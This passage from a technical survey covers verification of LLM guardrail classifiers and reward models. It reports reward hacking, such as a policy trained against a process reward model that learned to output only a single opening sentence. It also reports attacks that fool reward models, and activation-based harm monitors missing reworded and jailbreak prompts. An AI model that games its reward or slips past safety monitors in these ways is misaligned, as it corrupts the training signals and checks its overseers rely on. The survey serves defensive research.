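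The moving-average probe needs a linear program because the highest running average can occur at different tokens in different parts of the region. The program finds the smallest number t that is at least as large as every running average.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) describes a related design, Safety Polytope, which treats a text as safe only if features learned from its hidden state satisfy several linear constraints. A developer can prove that a whole box of features counts as safe by applying the closed form once per constraint. Proving that a whole box counts as unsafe takes a linear program, because different points in the box may violate different constraints. The features are computed from the hidden state by a learned step, so these results don't directly cover a box of hidden states.

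### A ball that matches real noise

A small ball around a sentence's vector rarely contains the vector of another sentence, but it can model the rounding noise on a server. Khatri (2026) measured this noise in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*. In bfloat16, changing how many texts the GPU processed together moved the vector at the last prompt token by a median of about 0.5% of its length for Gemma-3-4B, 1.0% for Qwen3-8B and 1.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

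If ε is 1% of the vector's length, the ball formula shows that noise of this size could change exactly the verdicts whose z is within 0.01·‖x₀‖·‖w‖ of the threshold. A real guarantee would need a larger radius, because half of the vectors move by more than the median. But the formula is for the worst case, in which the noise points exactly against w. In 4,096 dimensions, noise in a random direction would typically shift the score by about 1/64 as much.

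Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews and spam, then compared their verdicts on the same texts under different batch sizes and number formats. Only 0.076% of verdicts changed at the last prompt token.

Numerical noise matters more once the model starts generating text. With bfloat16, two runs that differed only in batch size had diverged to different tokens by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Where the tokens had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed. A small ball does not cover these changes, because the probe's input then comes from a different text.

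### Three guardrails and 10,000 harmful records

Kezins and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers from BERT, an encoder, and from two decoder-only models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The training data came from AEGIS 2.0, a safety dataset for guardrails. They then took 10,000 harmful examples from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, and recorded the vector that reached the head for each one.

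They built three kinds of region from these vectors: one box around all of them, several boxes around clusters, and a Gaussian mixture, which models the vectors as a mix of bell-shaped distributions. Like ANTONIO, they used singular value decomposition to rotate the boxes to fit the data. Rotating w in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the closed form stays exact.

They also chose two thresholds using a separate set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen records. The standard threshold balances missed harm against false alarms. The pessimistic one is the lowest score of any harmful record in that set.

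| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Harmful test records caught at the standard threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful records | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| One box, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Several boxes, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Gaussian coverage, standard threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
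| Gaussian coverage, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes". For the single boxes, though, the lowest scores in the table are enough to determine the result without the formula. Each box contains all the samples used to build it, and one of those samples scored 0.003 on the Llama classifier, against a threshold of 0.80, so that box was certain to return SAT.

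The researchers cite these low scores as evidence that the SAT verdicts are not artefacts of oversized boxes. The misses are real, but running the classifier on the 10,000 records was enough to find them. The Llama classifier had looked perfect only because the test set had 100 harmful records, too few to show rare misses. Some of the misses are also debatable. In one of the two printed examples, the prompt is a list of sexist stereotypes, but the reply is incoherent, inoffensive text about news articles.

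The result for several boxes is harder to interpret. Kezins and colleagues give one verdict for each set of boxes, so SAT means that at least one box in the set contains a counterexample. Their clustering method can leave unusual samples out of every cluster, possibly including the records with the lowest scores, so the counterexamples could be either real misses or points in empty corners of the boxes.

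#### How well do the boxes capture harm?

To test this, the researchers built boxes from 9,900 harmful records and checked how many of 100 others fell inside. A single box contained 83% of them for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Using several boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28%. The researchers attribute Llama's lower figures to its representations of harm being spread over a much wider area, as it is the larger model.

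The number of dimensions may explain most of the difference. In any one direction, a new vector has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones from the same distribution. Llama's vectors have 4,096 entries, and the smallest GPT-2 model's have 768. If the directions were independent, a new harmful record would fall inside the box about 86% of the time for GPT-2 and 44% for Llama, even if both models' representations were equally spread out.

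#### What does the Gaussian coverage measure?

If the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a linear head's z values are also Gaussian, with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The coverage is the share of the z distribution above the threshold. For a mixture of Gaussians, it is the weighted average of the coverage of each Gaussian.

For BERT, the researchers fitted one Gaussian cloud with a full covariance matrix, so the resulting bell curve has the same mean and variance as the 10,000 z values. Counting how many of the 10,000 records score above 0.48 would answer the same question without assuming a bell curve.

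The coverage figures also conflict with the ordinary tests. If 20% of harmful records scored below 0.80 on the Llama classifier, the chance of 100 random ones all scoring at least 0.80 would be about 2 in 10 billion. BERT's coverage of 55% is also hard to reconcile with catching 86% of the test records. Either the fitted curves describe the scores badly or the test records are unlike the other 10,000. Coverage is a property of the fitted distribution and doesn't guarantee anything about the prompts people will send.

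### Can a text produce the counterexample?

A counterexample in an empty corner of a box matters only if some text produces a vector at or near it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a decoder-only transformer, different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token, so a vector that came from a prompt identifies that prompt. Kezins and colleagues write that it is "fundamentally impossible" to turn a counterexample vector back into a prompt, which is too strong for a vector that did come from a text.

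The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. With smooth activation functions, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The first case is impossible because some choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights therefore give them different vectors with probability 1, and this remains true after training by gradient descent. The theorem covers models like GPT-2 and Llama but not encoders like BERT, and it can fail after quantisation.

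Recovering the prompt in practice is harder. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, needs the vector at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then repeats this for each later token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports that SIPIT recovered all 100 ten-token texts it was tested on from GPT-2, at 0.65 seconds per token. At its most accurate setting, the paper's own method, which searches among continuous embeddings before choosing each token, recovered 97.5% of 200 texts exactly.

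A counterexample from a box, however, is a single vector, not a sequence. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reconstruct text from the last token's vector alone. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, it recovered about half of the tokens and usually the topic, but it recovered a smaller share of the tokens in longer passages. A developer could decode a counterexample this way and run the resulting text through the classifier. If the text is clearly harmful and gets a low score, the classifier has a real miss. If it gets a high score, some other text might still produce a vector near the counterexample.

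Almost no vector in a box exactly matches one that a text produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, point out that there are only countably many prompts, so the vectors those prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space. They prove that steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, almost surely produces activations that no prompt produces.

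They don't show how close a prompt can come, which is what matters for a guardrail classifier. By the ball formula, if a counterexample's z is m below the threshold, the classifier also misses everything within m/‖w‖ of z. In the two-prompt example, the corner (0.5, 1.5) is 0.5 below the threshold and ‖w‖ is √5, so the classifier would miss any harmful text whose vector lies within about 0.22 of that corner.

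Most of a box may be far from the vector of any text. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the hidden states of several language models lie near a surface with about 15 to 22 dimensions, inside spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. A box extends in every direction, so most of its volume is probably away from that surface. But an attacker can write unusual texts, whose vectors may be far from those of ordinary texts.

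### Bounding what the backbone can produce

To close the gap, the developer would need a set that provably contains the vector of every text they care about. If the set is a box or ball, the closed form gives the exact worst case over it. But finding such a set requires bounding the backbone's outputs, and those bounds become very loose in deep transformers.

Letting the input embeddings take any values at all would make the task hopeless. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a transformer of the usual design can then produce any vector whatsoever. A block of such a network computes g(x) = x + f(N(x)), where N is the normalisation step. The proof that it can reach any target y is short:

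1. Normalisation limits the length of N(x), so the length of f(N(x)) never exceeds some number M.
2. The block reaches y if x = y − f(N(x)).
3. The right-hand side is continuous and sends the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself.
4. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any such function leaves at least one point in the ball where it was. That point is an x with g(x) = y.

The result also holds for stacked blocks, because each block can produce any input the next one requires. A bound on the backbone is therefore useful only if it restricts the input to real tokens or a small region around them.

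GPT-2 and Llama normalise the output vector once more after the last block, which confines it to the surface of a fixed ellipsoid. If the head reads the vector after this step, the developer can discard every part of the box outside the ellipsoid, and finding the lowest score in what remains is still an easy convex problem. This could remove some corners of the box that no input can reach, although most vectors on the ellipsoid would still correspond to no text.

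Even a good region around known harmful prompts may not contain rewordings of them. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of reading harm from activations on 15 language models, using prompts reworded or wrapped in persuasion and jailbreaks. In all 15 models, a classifier based only on word frequencies ranked harm better than Latent Guard, a published activation monitor, applied at the last token of the user's instruction.

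Activations read just before the reply did better, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But this gain tracked each model's decision to refuse, so such a monitor is least reliable on the harmful requests the model is willing to answer. If rewording moves a request's vector to the harmless side of the threshold, the reworded request gets through, even though a certificate for the region around the original wording is still true.

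## Can exact search find or rule out errors in reward models?

One harmful text that scores below the threshold proves an error in a guardrail classifier. A reward model has no such threshold, because only the differences between its scores matter. It makes an error when the worse of two answers scores higher, so an exact search has to look for such a pair.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an exact search on a full language reward model. The nearest results are exact searches on much smaller scoring functions and an exact formula for a reward model's last layer.

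### Writing the property for two answers

Let r(p, y) be the score for answer y to prompt p. The region is a set of pairs (y₁, y₂) in which y₁ is the better answer, and the solver looks for the minimum of

r(p, y₁) − r(p, y₂).

If the minimum is above zero, the reward model ranks every pair in the region correctly. Otherwise the pair at the minimum is a counterexample.

As in the monotonicity check described earlier, the MIP contains two copies of the network. The copies share weights but have separate activations and on-off variables. If each copy has 100 unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2²⁰⁰ on-off patterns instead of 2¹⁰⁰. In a decoder-only backbone, the activations at the prompt's tokens don't depend on the answer, so the copies can share those activations. If one answer is fixed, the developer can run the model on it and use the score as a threshold, so the MIP needs only one copy.

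Until 2026, the standard file format for verification problems could not express a property that applies one network to two inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version can, and the 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity problems that exist only in this version. None of the competition's 30 benchmarks is a reward model.

A verifier's result can depend on how the specification links the two answers. Suppose a toy reward model takes an answer's quality q, between 0 and 1, and its length v, between 0 and 3, and computes r = q + ReLU(v − 1). The first answer always has 0.5 more quality than the second. If both have the same length, the ReLU terms cancel and the first answer scores exactly 0.5 higher. A verifier that bounds each copy of the model separately can't prove that the first answer scores higher, because it gets a lower bound of 0.5 for the first answer and an upper bound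 of 2.5 for the second, and so a lower bound of −2 on the difference. Linear bounds that keep v as a shared variable raise this to −0.17, and splitting the range at v = 1 then proves that the first answer always scores higher.

If the lengths can differ, the property is false. A short answer with q = 0.5 and v = 0 scores 0.5, while a long one with q = 0 and v = 3 scores 2.

For a reward model with a linear head, the scores of two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt p differ by w·(Φ(p, y₁) − Φ(p, y₂)), because the constant b cancels. If one box of vectors represents good answers and another represents bad ones, the worst case is the lowest score in the first box minus the highest score in the second. The interval formula gives both scores exactly, whatever the size of the backbone. But as with guardrail classifiers, there may be no text that produces those vectors.

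### Where the ranking comes from

The toy model takes quality as an input, but a real reward model receives only text. The ranking of texts by quality has to come from outside the reward model, because if the model's own scores set the ranking, no pair would ever count as an error.

One way to define an error is to start from pairs with known labels. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, count an attack as successful if an edited version of a rejected response outscores the chosen one. This assumes that the edits don't make the rejected response better. They also count it as an error if inserting an unrelated sentence raises a response's score, because that edit should never help. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and Shihab and Afrin (2026) define errors this way in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests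 for Process Reward Models*.

For open-ended answers, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) relies on a separate judge, which can be a person or another model. The attack succeeds if the reward model scores y₁ above y₂ while the judge prefers y₂. An exact search could encode a judge network alongside the reward model, which would add two more network copies to the problem. A counterexample would then be a pair of answers on which the two models disagree, and a certificate would prove only that they never rank a pair in opposite ways.

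Even a perfect proof checker has this limitation. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

### Keeping to answers a model would write

A search without limits on the input tends to end far from real text. In any given direction, a ReLU network is linear beyond its last kink, so if the score is still rising there, it rises without limit. Restricting the search to a bounded region prevents this, but the maximum then tends to lie at the region's edge.

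Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, show how much the region of allowed inputs matters. They attacked process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. For Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, adding a single freely chosen embedding vector to flawed solutions raised the average reward substantially. The best single real token they found raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289. A string of 100 real tokens raised it to 0.954, and the same string raised the average from 0.305 to 0.924 on problems from another year's competition. The strings were mostly connectives such as "Therefore" and formatting tokens.

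A policy, which is the model being trained, would be unlikely to write such a string. The developer could therefore search only answers to which the policy assigns a probability of at least c. The search would then test whether training is likely to run into an error, rather than whether one exists. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/c answers qualify. If c is one in a million, the developer can list them all by extending only beginnings with a probability of at least c, much as exact decoding does for translation models. But if each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. To include ordinary answers of that length, c would have to be about that low, and up to 10³⁰ answers could qualify. That is too many to list, and a solver that works on the weights would have to encode the policy as well as the reward model.

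The training method determines how rare an error can be and still matter. Suppose the developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer with probability q can be kept only if it is among the n samples, which happens with probability at most nq. With 64 samples, an error that appears once in a billion answers affects at most 64 outputs in a billion. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model against policies that select answers this way. The training searches for a policy with a high score and adjusts the reward model to score that policy lower while still fitting the human comparisons.

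Reinforcement learning has no such cap, because every update can make a rewarded answer more common. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers and concluded that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. In one experiment they describe, researchers planted faults in a checker. When the trigger was "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a fault that fired only half the time. A certificate that covers only the answers the policy is currently likely to give could therefore become irrelevant as training continues, and the developer would have to repeat the search.

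### Exact search on small scoring functions

Control engineers already solve a problem of the same form, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. To prove that a controller returns a drone to its resting point, engineers train a network V, called a Lyapunov function, that behaves somewhat like a distance. V must be zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step of motion, so that V(g(x)) < V(x), where g(x) is the state that follows state x.

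Like the property for a reward model, this compares one network's scores for two linked inputs. But here the equations of motion determine which state should score lower, so the specification needs no human judgement. The two scores are equal at the resting point, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance there. A specification for a reward model would need a similar margin for answers of nearly equal quality.

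Engineers often train V in a loop. They train the network, use a verifier to search for a state that breaks the condition, add that state to the training data and train again. The loop ends when the verifier returns UNSAT, which proves that no state in the search region breaks the condition.

The networks in the competition's drone-controller and safety-certificate benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN solved every problem, are tiny, with between 275 and about 4,000 parameters. They were also already trained, so the results don't show how often a training loop ends in a proof.

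α,β-CROWN can also optimise a score directly. Li and colleagues use it to choose the sequence of control actions with the lowest predicted cost. Even if the search stops early, its bounds tell the engineer how much improvement is still possible.

Researchers in molecular design similarly use MIP encodings to find the molecule for which a trained network predicts the best properties. Linear constraints on atoms and bonds can restrict the search to chemically valid molecules, but no comparable constraints exist for sensible text.

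### How easily a training signal changes sign

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact worst case for the last layer of a reward model under changes to the model's weights rather than to the text.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer samples several answers to a prompt, scores them and subtracts the average score from each. The result is the answer's advantage, A. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, so a wrong sign reinforces a bad answer. Ono and colleagues ask how small a change to the reward model's parameters could flip the sign. Their general formula for this distance is

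Δ ≈ |A| / ‖∇A‖,

where ‖∇A‖ is the length of the gradient, the fastest rate at which A can change as the parameters change. The formula is exact if A depends linearly on the parameters, because the rate is then the same everywhere. For a whole transformer it is only a first-order estimate, which treats the network as linear around its current weights, and the true flip could be nearer or farther away. It also needs a separate gradient for every answer, which took too much memory for larger models.

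If only the weights w of a linear head can change, the answer is exact. Let h be the backbone's vector for an answer and h̄ the average vector for the group. Then A = w·(h − h̄), and adding δ to w changes A by δ·(h − h̄). The most damaging δ of a given length points directly along h − h̄ or directly against it, so

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Suppose w = (1, 1) and four answers have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (5, −4) and (−5, 4). Their average is (0, 0), so the first and third answers both have an advantage of 1. The first has Δ = 1, but the third has Δ = 1/√41, or about 0.16. A much smaller change to w would flip the sign of the third answer's advantage, because its vector is farther from the average.

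To first order, changing the backbone as well can only make the sign easier to flip, so the radius for the head is never smaller than the first-order radius for the whole model. The head's radius therefore doesn't guarantee that the sign will hold when the whole model changes. It was still a useful guide in tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, where it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same under random noise in all the weights.

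The training method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.5, the first answer keeps half its weight, while the third gets a weight of −2.2, so training makes it less likely. Ono and colleagues choose ε so that a set share of the answers in each batch have a radius below ε.

The table shows how often a stronger judge preferred the trained model's response to a human-written one. The tasks are TL;DR, which asks for summaries, and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

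| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training | With sign weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

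On AlpacaFarm, standard training made both models worse, which suggests reward hacking, and sign weighting prevented this decline. It added almost no computing time. Another method did better with Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, reaching 78.3%. Sign weighting also didn't replace the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. When that penalty was very small, true quality collapsed with or without sign weighting.

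The radius measures how fragile a verdict is, so it can't show whether the verdict is right. If a reward model's verdict on an answer is wrong but robust, Δ is large and the answer keeps nearly all its weight. The method also covers only answers already sampled from the policy, so it can't find other bad answers. For changes to an answer's vector instead of the weights, the radius is |A|/‖w‖, up to a factor that depends on the group size. This is essentially the ball formula for guardrail heads, and it is again unclear which vectors real text can produce.

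### What heuristic attacks have found

Finding errors in large reward models does not require exact search. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good response and one that exploits a known weakness. On average, the models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. For one kind of exploit, hedge stripping, one model preferred the good response in only 21.4% of pairs.

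Bukharin and colleagues automated the search with Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write responses that score high on the target reward model, R₁, and low on a second one, R₂. The attacker's reward is R₁ − λR₂, with λ well above 1, as long as R₁ exceeds the average score for ordinary responses. The table shows how often the attack succeeded according to three kinds of judge.

| Reward model attacked | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
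|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The first model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. The middle row also shows that an error rate can depend strongly on the judge.

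Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these failures to the training data, retrained the reward model and attacked it again. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, but the whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. The loop resembles the one for Lyapunov functions, but it ends when an attack fails rather than when a verifier returns a proof.

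An exact search could supply that proof for a stated region, but encoding two reward models with tens of billions of parameters isn't feasible. A smaller version would be feasible if R₁ and R₂ were two linear heads on the same backbone. R₁ − λR₂ and the condition on R₁ would then both be linear in the backbone's vector, so a linear program could find the exact maximum over a box of vectors. Like Adv-RM, this search would miss a bad response that both reward models overrate, because it relies on disagreement between them.

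Other researchers have built similar loops with different searches. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model's scores to guide a language model towards responses that the reward model misjudges. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to corrupt correct reasoning steps in ways that the reward model still accepts. Neither search can prove that the reward model has no remaining errors.

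Tamber and colleagues attacked a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B by editing rejected responses for up to 512 steps, keeping the 16 most promising versions at each step. Simple edits to characters and words succeeded on 93.3% of the responses, and word swaps suggested by another language model succeeded on 99.3%. Adversarial training lowered these rates to 62.7% and 97.0%. It helped much more against inserted sentences, which raised the score of a good response 2.33% of the time before training and 0.03% after. A language model judge preferred policies trained with the adversarially trained reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other policies in 39% to 43%.

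They warn that a smaller search budget makes a model look more robust than it is, so 62.7% is only a lower limit. Some responses that didn't fail within 512 steps might fail after more. An exact method could settle those cases for a fixed number of edits, but for more than a few edits it would need bounds on whole groups of versions, as with word substitutions. Allowing hundreds of edits also weakens the assumption that the rejected response is still the worse one.

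#### Process reward models

Shihab and Afrin looked for edits that make a correct solution wrong and yet raise its score. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, padding a solution with confident "verification" steps worked 44 times when the score was the average over all steps, but only once when it was the lowest step's score. The reason is simple algebra. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, adding m steps with an average of ū changes the overall average by

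m/(k + m) · (ū − r̄).

Three steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 have an average of 0.6 and a minimum of 0.2. Appending three steps that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.75 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. Appended text can't raise the minimum if the scores of earlier steps stay the same, as they do in a decoder-only model. This worst-case guarantee holds for a model of any size and needs no solver. It doesn't cover edits that rewrite or remove the lowest-scoring step.

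They also prove that fixing a large share of known attack types does not limit how severe the worst remaining one can be. In an artificial example with 576 types, fixing 96% of them left one at 62% of the original maximum severity. To bound the worst case, the developer needs to know the maximum distance d from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and the maximum rate L at which the score can change over that distance. If the tested attacks gain at most ε, then no attack gains more than ε + L·d. Verification methods can provide a valid L, but the bounds for TinyLlama discussed earlier multiply to about 10²⁷ over five layers, which would make the guarantee meaningless for scores between 0 and 1.

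Tiwari and colleagues also trained policies directly against two process reward models. With Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. On new problems, training raised the policy's average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style.

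Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had seemed much safer. Inserting 100 optimised tokens lowered its average reward on new problems from 0.287 to 0.245. But when a policy was trained against it, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the score of the worst step, and that sentence contains no mistake. A certificate that no inserted string could give a flawed solution a high reward could have been true without ruling out this failure. The developer would have needed to specify instead that an answer with no solution must score below a correct one. Running the reward model on two short texts would then have exposed the error.

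## Can exact search run over token sequences instead of weights?

The solvers described so far work on a network's weights, so they scale poorly to large backbones. Another approach treats the network as a black box and searches the tree of token strings, running the network forward on the strings it visits. The root of the tree is the empty string, and each branch adds one token. The network can be any size, because each step of the search requires one ordinary forward pass.

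The full tree is too big to explore, so an exact search needs a safe rule for discarding branches. One exists when the score never rises as the text grows. The probability that a language model gives a text has this property, because it is a product with one factor per token and no factor exceeds 1. For example, if the search has found a complete text with a probability of 0.001, it can discard a partial text with a probability of 0.0008, because no continuation can have a higher probability than that.

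### When the best translation is empty

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this rule to find the most probable translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under a neural English-German translation model. They started from the output of beam search, the usual approximate method, then searched depth-first, discarding any partial translation less probable than the best complete one so far. The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences.

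Beam search had hidden this because it builds translations one token at a time and keeps only the best few, say ten, at each step. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately. Ten other first words are probably more likely, so beam search drops the empty translation at the first step. But if the model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of only 0.0008, which is lower than that of the empty translation.

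Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences with a beam of ten, and still missed it for 53.6% with a beam of 100. These errors made the system usable, because the most probable translations were often poor. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, beam search scored 30.3 and exact search scored 2.1.

The training data contained no empty translations. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) attributes the preference partly to label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others. A full translation loses some probability at every word, and the losses multiply.

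A common remedy is to divide a translation's log-probability by its length. The score can then rise as the text grows, so the simple pruning rule is no longer safe. Stahlberg and Byrne had to keep a separate threshold for each length. They stopped any search that took more than a day, and their results for this version cover only 48.3% of the sentences.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran the same kind of search on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. With the base model LLaMA, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. With Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions or chat, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%.

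They argue that the most probable output of even a perfectly trained model can be bad. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so a bad text becomes the most probable output once the share of bad examples exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. At that share, a user would almost never see a bad text. The most probable output is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do, and a developer would rather know the total probability of all bad outputs.

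### Bounding the total probability

Computing that total exactly is infeasible in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves this with a model that writes m random bits, stops if they solve a given logic puzzle, and otherwise adds one more token before stopping. The probability that it stops right after the bits is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so computing it means counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding one. The paper also proves that finding the most probable complete text is NP-hard. As with ReLU networks, these results concern worst-case models.

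Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute bounds on the total instead. Their tool, also called BEAVER, takes a prompt, a language model and a checker, which is any deterministic program that reads a complete response and passes or fails it. It applies branch and bound to the tree of possible responses:

1. Pick the unresolved branch with the highest probability.
2. If it is a partial response, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add those branches to the tree.
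3. If it is a complete response, run the checker on it.
4. Repeat until no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

At any point in the search, the lower bound on the probability of a passing response is the total probability of the responses that have passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the responses still unresolved.

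Suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens: "ok", "leak" and a marker that ends the response. The checker fails any response that contains "leak".

| Step | Model runs so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the empty string: "ok" 0.6, "leak" 0.3, end 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run it on "ok" (0.6): end 0.36, "ok ok" 0.18, "ok leak" 0.06 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Check the complete response "ok" (0.36): pass | 2 | 0.36 | 1 |
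| Run the model on "leak" (0.3): end 0.24, "leak ok" 0.03, "leak leak" 0.03 | 3 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Check the complete response "leak" (0.24): fail | 3 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The model therefore gives a passing response with probability between 0.36 and 0.76. In this example no later token can undo a failure, so BEAVER could also close the "leak" branch as soon as it appears. The upper bound would then be 0.7 after a single run.

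Suppose the tolerance is 0.2. Any search of this kind has to run the model on every partial response with a probability above 0.2, here the empty string, "ok" and "leak". A search that always picks the most probable branch runs the model on only those three, because no branch is more probable than the one it grew from. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that this rule reaches every tolerance in the fewest possible runs.

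A search that tries likely failures first could decide sooner than the original rule whether some prompts are dangerous, and the theorem doesn't exclude this. In tests on two models, a search of this type needed 1.3 to 1.7 times as many runs as the original rule to reach the same tolerance, and it changed the number of prompts certified as risky by at most two.

### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. They checked responses for email addresses from a leaked corporate archive in the first task, insecure C and C++ code in the second, and toxic language in the third. Each task had 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary request with a system prompt designed to bring out bad behaviour. A prompt counts as risky if the response passes the check with a probability below 90%, and as safe otherwise. Each cell in the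 table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe and left undecided.

| Model | Toxicity | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

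Each prompt took about two minutes on these two tasks, with 32 running at once. All 300 prompts for a task took under 25 minutes on one GPU, or two GPUs for the largest model.

The baseline was a sampler that draws complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones that pass or fail. Its bounds are also sound, but drawing the same response again doesn't tighten them. Across the five models, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky on toxicity, while the sampler used 4.4 times as many model runs. On insecure code, BEAVER certified only 1.2 times as many. On the email task, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but the sampler needed 13 times as many runs.

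The toxicity figure is probably due in large part to the checker, which fails a response as soon as any opening part of it is toxic. BEAVER can then count every continuation as a failure at once, while the sampler counts only one complete response at a time. For prompts that produce toxic responses this often, ordinary statistics would also give near-certainty, though not the certainty that BEAVER gives. The budget of 2,500 runs allows 78 responses of 32 tokens. If half of them were toxic, the chance of that result from a model with a true rate of 10% would be far below one in a trillion.

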